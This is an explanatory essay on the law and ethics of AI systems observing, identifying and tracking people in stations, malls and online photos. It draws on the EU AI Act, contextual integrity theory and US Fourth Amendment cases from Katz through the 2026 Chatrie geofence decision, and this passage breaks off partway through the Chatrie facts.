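# Where AI systems may observe and identify people: boundaries between public, quasi-public and online settings

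## The question, the settings and the legal tests

Privacy in public is the idea that people keep some protection from being watched even in places where anyone can see them. Lawyers and philosophers debated it long before artificial intelligence, mostly in relation to police officers, press photographers and closed-circuit television. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the concept under that name in the late 1990s, and Nissenbaum (1998) cites the view that people on hiking trails, in subway cars and in bars ought to be free of invasive surveillance. AI systems make the issue more pressing because they remove the labour that used to limit watching. A guard can follow a few screens and recognise a few regulars, while software can describe everyone who passes a camera, compare each face with millions of others and store the result. Where the limits should fall is unsettled, though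 courts and privacy regulators have decided parts of the question, place by place, for more than half a century.

Most of the difficulty in drawing these boundaries arises in one ordinary day. A woman in a green coat crosses a railway station on her way to a shopping mall, where she goes into a pharmacy and comes out with a paper bag. That evening a stranger posts a photograph of a friend outside a café in the same mall, which anyone online can see. The woman is in the background, holding the bag.

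Suppose an AI system can process each of these images, because it runs on the station's or the pharmacy's cameras, or because somebody has uploaded the photograph and asked about it. May it describe the woman, name her, or link the three sightings and tell the person asking that she came through the station, visited the pharmacy and was outside the café at a certain hour? That person might be a station manager trying to return a lost purse, or a former partner she has moved away from.

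### Describing, naming and linking

Observation means sensing or describing a person without establishing who they are. "A woman in a green coat is walking towards the exit" is an observation, and so is a count of the people in the hall. Identification links an observed person to a name, an account or a record. An AI system can identify the woman through a face search, or by reading her name on a pharmacy label or in a photo caption. Tracking joins observations of one person across times or places, and it can be done without a name. For example, a system that knows the woman only as person 4,117 can still follow her from the platform to the pharmacy door.

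Public debate often uses "facial recognition" for all of these acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the term has no universally accepted definition. Some authors include face detection, which finds faces in an image and can be used to count passers-by, and face analysis, which estimates traits such as age or sex. Of two bills before the same Congress, one would cover systems that infer a person's emotions, associations or location, and the other would cover only systems that establish or confirm who someone is. A ban that used the first bill's definition could apply to a camera that estimates people's moods without identifying them.

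Observation can also be harmful. The EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits systems that use a person's bodily data to guess their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership or sexuality, whether or not the system knows who the person is. The *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that the ban does not cover categorising people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses. A system that guesses a woman's religion from her face is therefore banned, while one that remarks on the cross around her neck is not, although a person reading either output may form much the same belief about her.

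The line between tracking and identification is also less clear in law than it looks on paper. The guidelines treat systems for following people, for example to see which way a suspect runs, as possible cases of biometric identification. There is a practical reason to agree, because software that follows the woman from one camera to the next by her face or gait has to compare the second image with the first, which then serves as a reference database.

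### From a camera image to a match

A face recognition program has three parts, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The first, a detector, finds a face in the picture, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often only 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. The second, a feature extractor, is now a neural network that converts the pixel values into a list of numbers through many layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. This list is the faceprint, which engineers usually call a template. The National Academies discourage the word "faceprint" because a fingerprint is an image and the numbers are only derived from one, but the word remains common in public debate. Developers train the network on varied photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, so that two pictures of the same person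 yield similar lists despite changes in light, angle, expression and age.

The third part, the comparator, takes two faceprints and returns a single number, the similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between faceprints a and b, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the score is never a plain yes or no, and the operator picks a threshold above which it counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

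The number of false matches depends partly on how many comparisons the system makes. Verification compares one face with one stored faceprint, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. Identification searches a whole database. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in every million pairs of strangers. A phone that makes a single comparison would rarely make this error, but a search through 12 million faces would return about twelve wrong people, plus the right one if she is in the database.

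The National Academies report that the best facial recognition algorithms of 2023, searching police photographs of 12 million people, returned the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches. Those were posed, well-lit photographs of people facing the camera, and accuracy falls sharply without such conditions. A woman walking through a station with her head turned, or standing small and blurred behind someone else, is much harder to identify. Error rates also differ between groups. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 study, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which some systems built on older methods detected 99.7 percent of lighter-skinned subjects' faces but about 76 percent of darker-skinned subjects' faces in certain realistic tests.

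Deleting the photograph but keeping the faceprint does not make the record anonymous. Software can, with some difficulty, turn a faceprint back into an image that resembles the original face, and it can also infer facts such as the person's sex from the faceprint.

### What kind of place a mall is

Streets, squares and parks are fully public, because anyone may be there for nearly any purpose. A home or a staff office is private because its occupier decides who comes in. A quasi-public place is open to the public but is privately owned or run for a limited purpose. A mall is the usual example. A railway station is also quasi-public, even when the state owns it, because people go there to travel. So is an online group with thousands of members that admits almost anyone who asks.

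Ownership, openness and purpose often agree about a place. For a mall they can give three different answers.

In *Appleby and Others v The United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights considered a ban on campaigning in a privately owned town centre. A development corporation set up by the British government had built the centre in Washington, north-east England, and sold it to a private company, Postel, in December 1987. It had two hypermarkets, other large shops, walkways and parking for about 3,000 cars, with public services close by. The owner refused to let residents demonstrate or hand out leaflets there against a local development plan. The British government objected to what it called an "ill-defined concept of 'quasi-public' land", and the Court found no violation because the ban had not removed every effective means of campaigning. A judge who dissented in part argued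 that the authorities cannot shed all responsibility for rights by privatising the place where people exercise them.

*Appleby* concerned speech. People handing out leaflets are doing something on the owner's land against the owner's wishes, whereas the woman in the pharmacy only wants others to refrain from something. The ruling therefore does not settle how much privacy she has there, but the judges clearly gave ownership great weight even though the mall had become the town centre.

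The same mall is public if the test is openness. The AI Act's *Recital 19*, an explanatory passage in the law, counts any physical space as publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people may enter, whoever owns it and even if entry requires a ticket or a minimum age. Its examples include shops, banks, cinemas and railway stations. The Act forbids live biometric identification for law enforcement in such spaces, with narrow exceptions. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives police cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall as an example of what the ban covers.

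The answer also depends on purpose, because the ban applies only to law enforcement. If the mall's owner runs the same software on the same cameras to recognise returning customers, the ban does not apply, though data protection law and the Act's rules for high-risk systems may. The ban does apply if the police instruct and supervise the owner in doing it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a site's status can also vary by area or by time. An airport's halls are publicly accessible but its border control area is not, and a park inside a gated estate can be publicly accessible during its opening hours and not afterwards. Online spaces fall outside the definition of a publicly accessible space because they are not physical, so this ban does not protect the woman once the stranger has posted the photograph.

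A context boundary is a point at which a rule about observing or identifying people changes because the setting or the use of the information has changed. The mall has several: the pharmacy's door, the badge reader at the staff entrance, and the moment when the owner's recordings go to the police.

### Whom the law binds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have applied the test of a reasonable expectation of privacy, which protects what a person seeks to keep private if society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The amendment binds federal agents, state and city police, and other government officials, but not a mall owner, a pharmacy chain, an AI developer or a stranger with a phone, unless they act on the government's behalf. A company may therefore do things without a warrant that the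 police could not.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. It too binds states, so people can bring complaints to the Court in Strasbourg only against a state. But the Court has long held that states must also protect people's private lives from one another. A state can lose a case because its laws or courts failed to protect someone from an employer or a magazine. The Convention therefore affects companies indirectly. The campaigners in *Appleby* relied on a similar duty under the Convention's articles on expression and assembly, but the Court held that it did not require the state to give them access to the mall.

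Data protection law applies directly to private actors. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company or public body that decides why and how to process information about identifiable people. A separate directive covers police work against crime. The strictest rules apply to certain categories of data, including faceprints used to single out a person. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, so the stranger has no duties to the woman under it while the picture stays in a family album. Posting the picture publicly online usually ends the exemption. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states and cities restrict face recognition, especially by the police.

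The same act can be forbidden, regulated or freely allowed, depending on who does it and where. If the station is in Chicago and a police officer links the three sightings, the question is constitutional. If the mall's owner links them in Hamburg, the question is mainly one of data protection. A private person who links them at home with an AI assistant may fall outside both constitutional and data protection law.

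### Contextual integrity and the pharmacy visit

Each of these laws starts with the person or body that acts, whereas contextual integrity, the theory Nissenbaum developed from the earlier work on privacy in public, starts with the movement of information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory because the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about surveillance in public. Under contextual integrity, people can share information and keep their privacy, as long as the information flows according to the legitimate norms of the setting it came from. The woman therefore loses no privacy by telling the pharmacist about her illness.

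To judge a flow of information, one has to specify its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for instance in confidence, with consent, by sale or because a law requires it. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate. In her mortgage example, a credit bureau sends the applicant's credit report to the bank, and the transmission principle is the applicant's signed waiver.

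| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | The woman | The pharmacist | The woman | Her medicine, and so her illness | Professional confidence |
| Security recording | The pharmacy | The guard on duty | Every customer | Appearance and time of visit | For dealing with theft |
| Photograph | The stranger | Anyone online | The friend, and the woman by accident | Appearance, place, the paper bag | Posted without her knowledge |
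| Linked sightings | The AI system | Whoever asks | The woman | Name, journey, pharmacy visit | None, beyond the asking |

Customers know the norms for the prescription, and probably accept the recording on the terms shown. If the guard mentions the visit to the woman's employer, only the recipient and the purpose change, but that is enough to make it a new flow of information. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (2026), a study of how AI companies refer users to the authorities, states the rule that if even one element changes, one must ask again whether the flow is justified. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which deals with AI systems that remember past conversations, describes the harm as contextual migration, in which information legitimately held in one setting moves into another where different norms apply. Linking the three sightings does this, because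 the combined answer carries a fact about the woman's health out of the pharmacy, even though each holder may have obtained its image properly.

The theory also addresses the defence that the photograph was already public. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, note that OpenAI and Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches of pictures gathered from the web, have defended their practices by saying that they collect only "publicly available" data. That phrase describes the information but not who receives it, in what role or on what conditions. A friend who recognises the woman in the picture and a company that computes her faceprint from it are different recipients with different purposes.

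"Context" here means a social domain such as healthcare, education or family life, each with its own roles and aims. A place matters more for its social function, for example as a church or a hospital, than for its position on a map. In the main study in *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people judged scenarios in which somebody collected location data. Their expectations did not follow the division between public and private. Respondents across the studies were far more sensitive to tracking that revealed a place, such as home, work or a shop, than to tracking described as satellite coordinates, and they objected most to data brokers. This suggests that disclosing that someone was at a pharmacy is more serious than disclosing her coordinates, even where the coordinates would reveal that she was there.

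Under the theory, a flow that breaks an established norm is suspect but may still be justified. Nissenbaum asks how the new flow affects the interests of everyone concerned, whether it is fair and respects values such as liberty and equal treatment, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The last question gives a reason to protect the pharmacy visit beyond the woman's embarrassment, because people who fear exposure may put off treatment and harm others as well as themselves. The same reasoning can favour a new flow. If she has dementia and has been missing since morning, linking the sightings to bring her home may pass all three tests.

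The mall's corridor is harder to judge. Nissenbaum observes that courts and hospitals have many rules about information, while shopping malls and informal gatherings have few. In the corridor outside the pharmacy there may be no settled norm to break, and the judgement then rests almost wholly on interests and values, about which people disagree. Critics object that Nissenbaum's theory only describes existing customs.

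### Should a developer borrow these tests?

A behaviour policy is a developer's written rules for what its AI system will and will not do. No law obliges a developer to write the Fourth Amendment into its policy, but the case law is still a useful guide. Courts and regulators have often had to decide between somebody with a reason to look and somebody with a reason not to be seen, and to explain their decisions on particular facts. Losing parties and dissenting judges have attacked their reasoning, and new devices have tested it, so it has faced far more scrutiny than a developer's own intuitions. The considerations also apply to AI systems. Martin and Nissenbaum, reviewing court decisions on location data, group the factors that mattered under who collected the data, how they did it and what somebody could infer from it. The same questions can be asked about an AI system looking at the woman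 in the green coat.

The main argument against borrowing these legal tests is that judges made many of them to restrain the police. A finding that officers needed no warrant to watch someone in the street means only that the Constitution did not forbid it. It does not mean that the watching was decent, or that a company or a jealous neighbour may do the same. Nissenbaum remarks that most of the practices people find shocking when they learn of them operate under a "halo of legality". A policy that allowed everything lawful would therefore allow much that people resent.

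Expectations are also a weak basis for a legal test. Martin and Nissenbaum argue that the rule about things in plain view worked when people observed with their own eyes and took notes on paper, but fails in places full of networked sensors. People may also not know what to expect. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older adults who used voice assistants and found that they did not know who could access their data. Five people are too few to tell us much about the population, but a test that asks what people expect will protect them badly wherever they do not understand the device.

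Contextual integrity avoids the focus on police but has its own weakness. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), predicts that it would favour companies if judges adopted it as a legal standard. Someone has to choose which older setting the new one resembles and decide whether the new flow of information serves that setting's purposes. Both choices are open to argument, and the party with more money and more practice in court will tend to win. Diamantis is writing about courts, which at least have a neutral judge. The worry seems stronger when a developer applies the theory to its own product, because the developer makes both choices itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

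Rules for AI systems can sensibly borrow the facts that courts found important and the reasons they gave, but should give much less weight to who won. Police can arrest people, which is a reason to restrict them more tightly than a private user. But police also leave records, need warrants for some searches and answer to judges afterwards. A former partner who asks an AI assistant where the woman in a photograph lives faces none of those checks, so a rule strict enough for the police may be too lax for that request.

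## A phone booth and a thermal camera

The reasonable expectation of privacy test comes from a case about a public telephone booth. In the 1960s FBI agents were investigating a man named Katz for sending betting information by telephone from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, a federal crime. From watching him, they knew that he used the booth at about the same time each morning. They attached a microphone and recorder to the outside of the booth and recorded his side of the calls six times, for about three minutes each on average. The one time they picked up another person's words, they did not listen to them. A federal court in California admitted the recordings and convicted him.

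The appeal court upheld the conviction because no agent had physically entered the booth. Physical entry had long been the usual test. In 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court decided that tapping telephone wires was not a search, and in 1942 it said the same of agents who listened to a man's office through the wall of the next room. *Katz v. United States* (1967) abandoned the test. Justice Stewart wrote for the majority that it made no constitutional difference whether the device penetrated the wall of the booth. Justice Black dissented, arguing that eavesdropping was an ancient practice, well known to the framers of the Fourth Amendment, who would have used suitable words if they had wanted to restrict it.

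The booth was partly glass, and the government argued that Katz was as visible inside it as he would have been outside. Stewart answered that Katz had gone in to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye. Someone who shuts the door and pays for the call is entitled to assume that nobody is broadcasting the conversation. Stewart also relied on the booth's function, writing that a narrower reading of the Constitution would ignore the vital role of the public telephone in private communication.

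The agents had shown some restraint, and the Court agreed that a judge could have authorised what they did. It still reversed the conviction, because the agents had set their own limits and no judge had reviewed those limits beforehand.

### Exposed to whom?

A phone booth is a quasi-public place, open to anyone but only for making calls. Later courts took their test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which read the earlier cases as requiring that the person had shown an actual expectation of privacy and that society was prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Katz met the first requirement by shutting the door. Harlan considered the second met because the booth was a "temporarily private place", open to the public at other times but private while somebody was using it. A conversation in the open would fail the second requirement, even if the speakers wanted to be alone.

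Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", but in the next sentence he wrote that what a person knowingly exposes to the public has no protection, even at home. By the first sentence, the woman in the green coat keeps her protection when she walks into the railway station, but by the second she seems to lose it at the entrance, because she cannot cross the hall without exposing her face, her coat and the direction she is walking in. Stewart added that the Constitution may protect what people try to keep private even in an area accessible to the public, but he gave no general method for distinguishing that from what they knowingly expose. Harlan remarked that saying what protection people have still generally requires referring to a place.

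One way to reconcile the sentences is to consider each kind of information separately. Katz exposed his appearance and habits but not his words, and the Court did not object that the agents had used his routine to time the recordings. By the same reasoning, the woman exposes her coat to everyone in the station but does not obviously expose her name, because strangers cannot tell it from her face, though face recognition software sometimes can. Whether she has exposed her name therefore depends on whether the standard is what a stranger can perceive or what the software can.

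### Looking down from the air

The justices considered that question in three cases about aircraft. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara had an anonymous tip that marijuana was growing in a back yard, hidden from the ground by a six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner one. Two officers trained to recognise the plant flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet and saw, with the naked eye, plants eight to ten feet tall. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not a search and needed no warrant. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the yard was part of the curtilage, the area around a home that shares much of its protection. But "any member of the public" who glanced down from that airspace could have seen the same thing. It did not matter that the officers had flown there to look at this yard.

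On the same day the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). The Environmental Protection Agency had hired a photographer to take pictures of a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan from 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet. The aerial mapping camera cost more than $22,000, and under magnification its pictures showed pipes and wires half an inch thick. Dow had fences, guards and alarms, but covering the plant would have been prohibitively expensive. Burger again held that there was no search, since anyone with an aeroplane and an aerial camera could have taken the photographs. He acknowledged that using equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might need a warrant. He noted in a footnote that the pictures showed no identifiable human faces, which would have raised more serious privacy concerns.

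*Florida v. Riley* (1989) involved a lower flight. A sheriff's officer in a helicopter circled twice at 400 feet over a greenhouse behind a mobile home and saw marijuana through gaps where two roof panels were missing. The Court again found no search, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought it enough that the public could legally have flown there. Justice O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, objected that flight rules exist to promote air safety, not to protect privacy. She asked instead whether members of the public flew at that height regularly enough to make the expectation of privacy unreasonable. Riley lost on that test too, because he had offered no evidence that such flights were uncommon.

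Justice Brennan, dissenting, imagined police using a silent helicopter, hovering just above an enclosed patio, to see what people were reading and who had come to dinner. Nothing in the four justices' reasoning clearly prevented this, as long as the flight was legal. Brennan pointed out that a majority of the Court, counting O'Connor and the dissenters, agreed that the question was how often the public actually looked from where the police had flown.

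All three decisions compare the police with an imaginary member of the public, and the result depends on what that person is allowed to use. In *Ciraolo* it was a seat in a plane, and in *Dow Chemical* an expensive camera as well. O'Connor's version is the most protective because it considers what people ordinarily do, rather than what somebody could do. But all the versions treat looking as a single act. In the station, one commuter could notice the woman's coat, another could see her enter the pharmacy and a third might know her name. The comparison shows that someone could have learned each fact, but it does not show that anyone could have learned all three about her, let alone about everybody in the hall.

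### The heat of a garage wall

At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, a federal agent and a colleague sat in a car across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, and pointed a thermal imager at it. The agent suspected that Kyllo was growing marijuana, which usually requires hot, high-intensity lamps when grown indoors. The device detected infrared radiation from the outside of the building and displayed cool areas in black and hot ones in white. It could not see through walls or windows and showed no people. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the home, and much warmer than the neighbouring homes in the same building. Based on the scan, some tips and the utility bills, a judge issued a warrant, and agents found more than 100 plants.

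In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the scan was itself a search. Under Justice Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without physically entering it. The rule applies "at least" where the technology "is not in general public use".

The government replied that the imager had measured only heat that had already left the house. Scalia pointed out that the microphone in *Katz* had picked up only sound that had reached the outside of the booth. It also did not matter that the warmth of a wall seems trivial. Scalia wrote that inside the home "all details are intimate details", and that even this crude device might show what time someone took a bath each night. If the rule depended on how intimate the information was, officers could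 not know in advance whether a scan was lawful.

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, compared escaping heat to the smell of cooking, which enters the public domain when it leaves the kitchen. He added that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. The agents had measured the outside of a building and drawn a conclusion about the inside, and Stevens argued that drawing conclusions cannot be a search. Scalia agreed that an inference alone is not a search, but held that the measurement was. This shared point may matter more for AI systems than the dispute over measurement, because much of what an AI system does with a photograph is inference from an image that somebody took lawfully. On the reasoning of both opinions, concluding from the paper bag that the woman has probably bought medicine would not in itself be a search, even if the software detected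 details that no human viewer would notice.

*Kyllo* also gives her little help in the station, because it draws its firm line at the front door of a house. Scalia conceded that the *Katz* test may be difficult to refine for telephone booths and cars. The home was easier because the common law already supplied a minimum of privacy that everyone acknowledged.

### When the device becomes ordinary

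The condition about general public use weakens even that line. Stevens complained that the majority did not say how much use was enough, and he doubted that the imager fell short. Manufacturers had made close to 1,000 units of this model, between 4,000 and 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product. Anyone could rent one from half a dozen national companies by calling a toll-free number. Stevens also called the condition "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy was likely to grow as the equipment became easier to get. Scalia answered in a footnote that the factor came from *Ciraolo*, where the Court had relied on the fact that flying was routine. Thermal imaging was clearly not routine, he wrote, so the Court declined to reexamine the factor in this case.

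Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now sell for a few hundred dollars, and householders use them to find draughts, damp and overheating wires. A literal reading of the condition suggests that the police could now scan Kyllo's garage without a warrant, even though its walls hide the same things they did in 1992.

The opinion leaves some room to avoid that result. The words "at least" suggest that the Court ruled only on uncommon devices and left common ones open, although Scalia's closing statement of the rule repeats the condition without them. A better way to avoid the result is to borrow O'Connor's question from the helicopter case and ask what people regularly do with a device instead of how many own one. Many households may have a thermal camera, but few people point it at a neighbour's bedroom wall, so the neighbour still has good reason not to expect it.

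This reading also suits AI systems better than counting how many people have a device. Almost anyone with a phone can use software that describes photographs, and websites offer face searches to the public, but that does not mean people in a station expect strangers to look up their names. An expectation based on how people usually behave can survive the spread of these tools, but even O'Connor's test would stop protecting it if looking up strangers became common.

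### Circular and shrinking expectations

Critics have long called the *Katz* test circular. If the Supreme Court rules that police may fly over gardens, people then have reason to expect such flights, so the ruling makes itself correct. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* lists Justices Alito, Kennedy, Scalia and Stevens and the judge Richard Posner among those who have worried about this, but argues that the concern is misplaced. Rulings can have this effect only if people learn of them and change their expectations to match, which is a question of fact. In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, a presentation of research in progress, Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) say that fear of circularity is widespread but evidence of it is limited. They also report that surveys since 1993 have found gaps between what people expect and what courts assume they expect. If rulings strongly shaped expectations, these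 gaps would probably close over time. Jacobi and Jaeger set out to study, among other questions, whether the gaps have closed or widened.

The objection that expectations shrink as devices spread is harder to dismiss. Justice Powell made it in his partial dissent in *Dow Chemical*, warning that a test based on the manner of surveillance would permit the "gradual decay" of Fourth Amendment rights as technology advanced. Tokson (2016), in *Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy*, adds that courts often rely on what people know about surveillance practices and new technologies when they decide which expectations are reasonable. On this logic, a station that put up a notice about its face recognition cameras would inform passengers but also weaken their claim to be left alone.

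*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) offers an answer to both objections, though its main subject is why Fourth Amendment rules look so inconsistent. Kerr, a law professor, begins with an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. The police may watch anyone in public and ask questions, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and, ordinarily, a warrant to search a home. These rules give the police a certain amount of power, which a new tool changes even if the rules stay the same. The telephone, for example, helped criminals because conspirators no longer had to travel to meetings that an officer could observe. Kerr argues that judges respond by trying to restore the earlier balance, tightening the rules when technology makes evidence much easier for the police to obtain and loosening them when it makes evidence much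 harder to obtain. He calls this equilibrium adjustment.

*Kyllo* is among Kerr's clearest examples. In Year Zero, an agent who wanted to know how warm a house was inside had to enter it. The imager let agents find out from outside, and the Court restored the earlier protection by requiring a warrant. Kerr puts the aerial cases in a different category, where suspects take measures against surveillance and the police find ways around them. On that view, the ten-foot fence had made the yard harder to watch, and the plane restored some of the police's ability to see it.

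If courts work this way, the standard is the privacy people had before the device arrived, and neither a recent ruling nor sales of thermal cameras can lower it. Scalia wrote that his rule preserved the degree of privacy that existed when the nation adopted the Fourth Amendment. His condition that the device not be in general public use fits badly with that aim, because later camera sales don't change how private a house was in 1791.

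Kerr states several of the theory's limits himself. He claims only that judges try to restore the balance, and takes no position on whether they succeed, because past levels of police power are hard to measure. He also does not claim that the balance of Year Zero was the right one. He advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled before ruling on it, because early rules are likely to be wrong. The *Kyllo* decision came more than nine years after the scan. AI changes every few months, so following this advice could leave people without a rule for a very long time.

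Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, replied that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases or help with the hardest ones. Kerr, in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, restated the claim as one about much, but not necessarily all, of today's law. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he has since cited the Court's rulings on smartphone searches and, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), on phone location records as proof that the Court has adopted the method.

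How Kerr's argument applies to public places depends on how one describes Year Zero. If the baseline is the rule that police may watch anyone in public, a camera that identifies every passenger changes nothing. If the baseline is what police could achieve by watching, the camera changes a great deal, because an officer on foot could follow only one suspect at a time. The second description fits his argument better, because his concern is how much power a rule gives police once their tools have changed.

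Although the idea concerns the police, a developer could borrow it by asking what a stranger in the same station could have learned about the woman without the system. The stranger could have noticed her coat and which way she was walking, but not her name or where she had been that morning.

### Asking the public

Judges who apply the *Katz* test usually decide for themselves what society considers reasonable. In *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*, Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) asked members of the public to rate how intrusive various police methods were and compared the ratings with the Supreme Court's holdings. Jacobi and Jaeger summarise the result as a disconnect between the privacy people expect and the privacy that precedent says they expect, and report that later studies have confirmed it. Slobogin and Schumacher urged judges to use such research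 instead of relying on their own reflection, as did *Quantifying Katz*, a later empirical study.

In a related study of DNA, *A World of Difference?*, Slobogin and Hazel found that ratings of intrusiveness depended mainly on where the genetic information was held, and less on what the information was or why the police wanted it. This is close to what contextual integrity would predict. They conclude that police should need a judge's authorisation, though not necessarily a traditional warrant, to search genetic databases held outside government.

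How much weight such ratings deserve is disputed. A review of Slobogin's book *Privacy at Risk*, which proposes matching the justification for a search to its intrusiveness, objects that public perceptions do not accurately measure the privacy interests at stake. Ratings of intrusiveness also measure something slightly different from the expectation of privacy in *Katz*. A passenger may find face recognition in a station highly intrusive and still fully expect it. A judge applying the test literally would have to count that expectation against her, but a developer can give more weight to how much she minds.

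## Phone location and number-plate cameras

The officers in the aerial cases and in *Kyllo* each looked at one place for a short time. Following a person is harder to judge because each sighting may be lawful on its own. If one officer sees the woman in the green coat leave the station and another sees her reach the mall, neither has searched her. In four main cases since 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court has considered whether many such sightings can add up to a search, and its answer has changed as tracking devices have improved.

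### From a beeper to a month of GPS data

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers who suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform. Its signal helped them follow the car carrying the container to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in travelling from one place to another when anyone along the route can see the car. Knotts objected that this reasoning would let the police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that different constitutional principles might apply if such dragnet surveillance ever occurred.

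A beeper only helps officers who are already following a car, and it keeps no record. A GPS tracker records a car's movements without anyone having to follow it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached one to a Jeep driven by Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded where it went for 28 days. All nine justices found that this was a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the fact that officers had physically attached a device to private property. An overlapping group of five thought the tracking itself invaded Jones's privacy, even on public roads.

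Justice Alito, writing for four of that second group, reasoned that following a suspect for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, so people reasonably assumed that nobody was recording every trip they made. This protection is often called practical obscurity, meaning that information is accessible but takes too much effort to find and connect. Alito would have allowed brief tracking on public streets. He did not say when tracking becomes too long, only that four weeks was too long. Justice Sotomayor worried about short periods too, since one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal a great deal.

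The appeals court in Washington had already treated the 28 days as a single unit. Its reasoning is now known as the mosaic theory, which holds that many individually harmless observations can together invade privacy. Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) explains how large a change this was. Until *Jones*, courts had judged each step of an investigation separately, so a thousand sightings that were not searches individually could not add up to one. Under the mosaic theory, a court considers the whole sequence. One visit to a pharmacy reveals little about the woman in the green coat. Visits every Tuesday, each after a stop at the same hospital, suggest a course of treatment, although no single camera recorded one.

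### Seven days of phone records

Phones connect to nearby cell towers whenever they are in use, and phone companies keep a record of the times and towers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies obtained such records without a warrant. The records gave an average of 101 locations a day for one suspect, Timothy Carpenter. Each location was an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, which was precise enough to place his phone near the robberies as they happened.

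The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search. It thought them more revealing than a tracker on a car, because people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police must also decide whom to follow before they attach a tracker, whereas phone companies hold records on everybody, so officers can choose a suspect afterwards and look up their past movements.

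The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people have no constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply it, reasoning that phone owners do not share their location in any ordinary sense, since a phone sends it out without the owner doing anything and living without a phone is barely possible.

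One of the two phone companies had been ordered to produce seven days of records, and the Court ruled only that seven days was enough to require a warrant. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without one. The seven-day figure came from the facts of the case, not from a theory of when records become revealing, so lower courts had little guidance on periods such as six days or six hours.

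### Two hours around a bank robbery

The Supreme Court took up that question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Witnesses and security footage suggested he was talking on a phone as he approached. The police had no suspect, so they searched by location. They drew a geofence, a virtual perimeter, with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, and a magistrate issued a warrant requiring Google to hand over data about the phones inside it.

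The data came from Google's Location History, which more than 500 million people worldwide had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, using GPS, Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers. It could locate the phone to within 20 metres and estimate its height, and therefore which floor of a building it was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

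Google first gave the officers records, without names, for the 19 users who had been inside the circle in the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including places outside the circle. The officers then chose three, and Google gave their names and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after.

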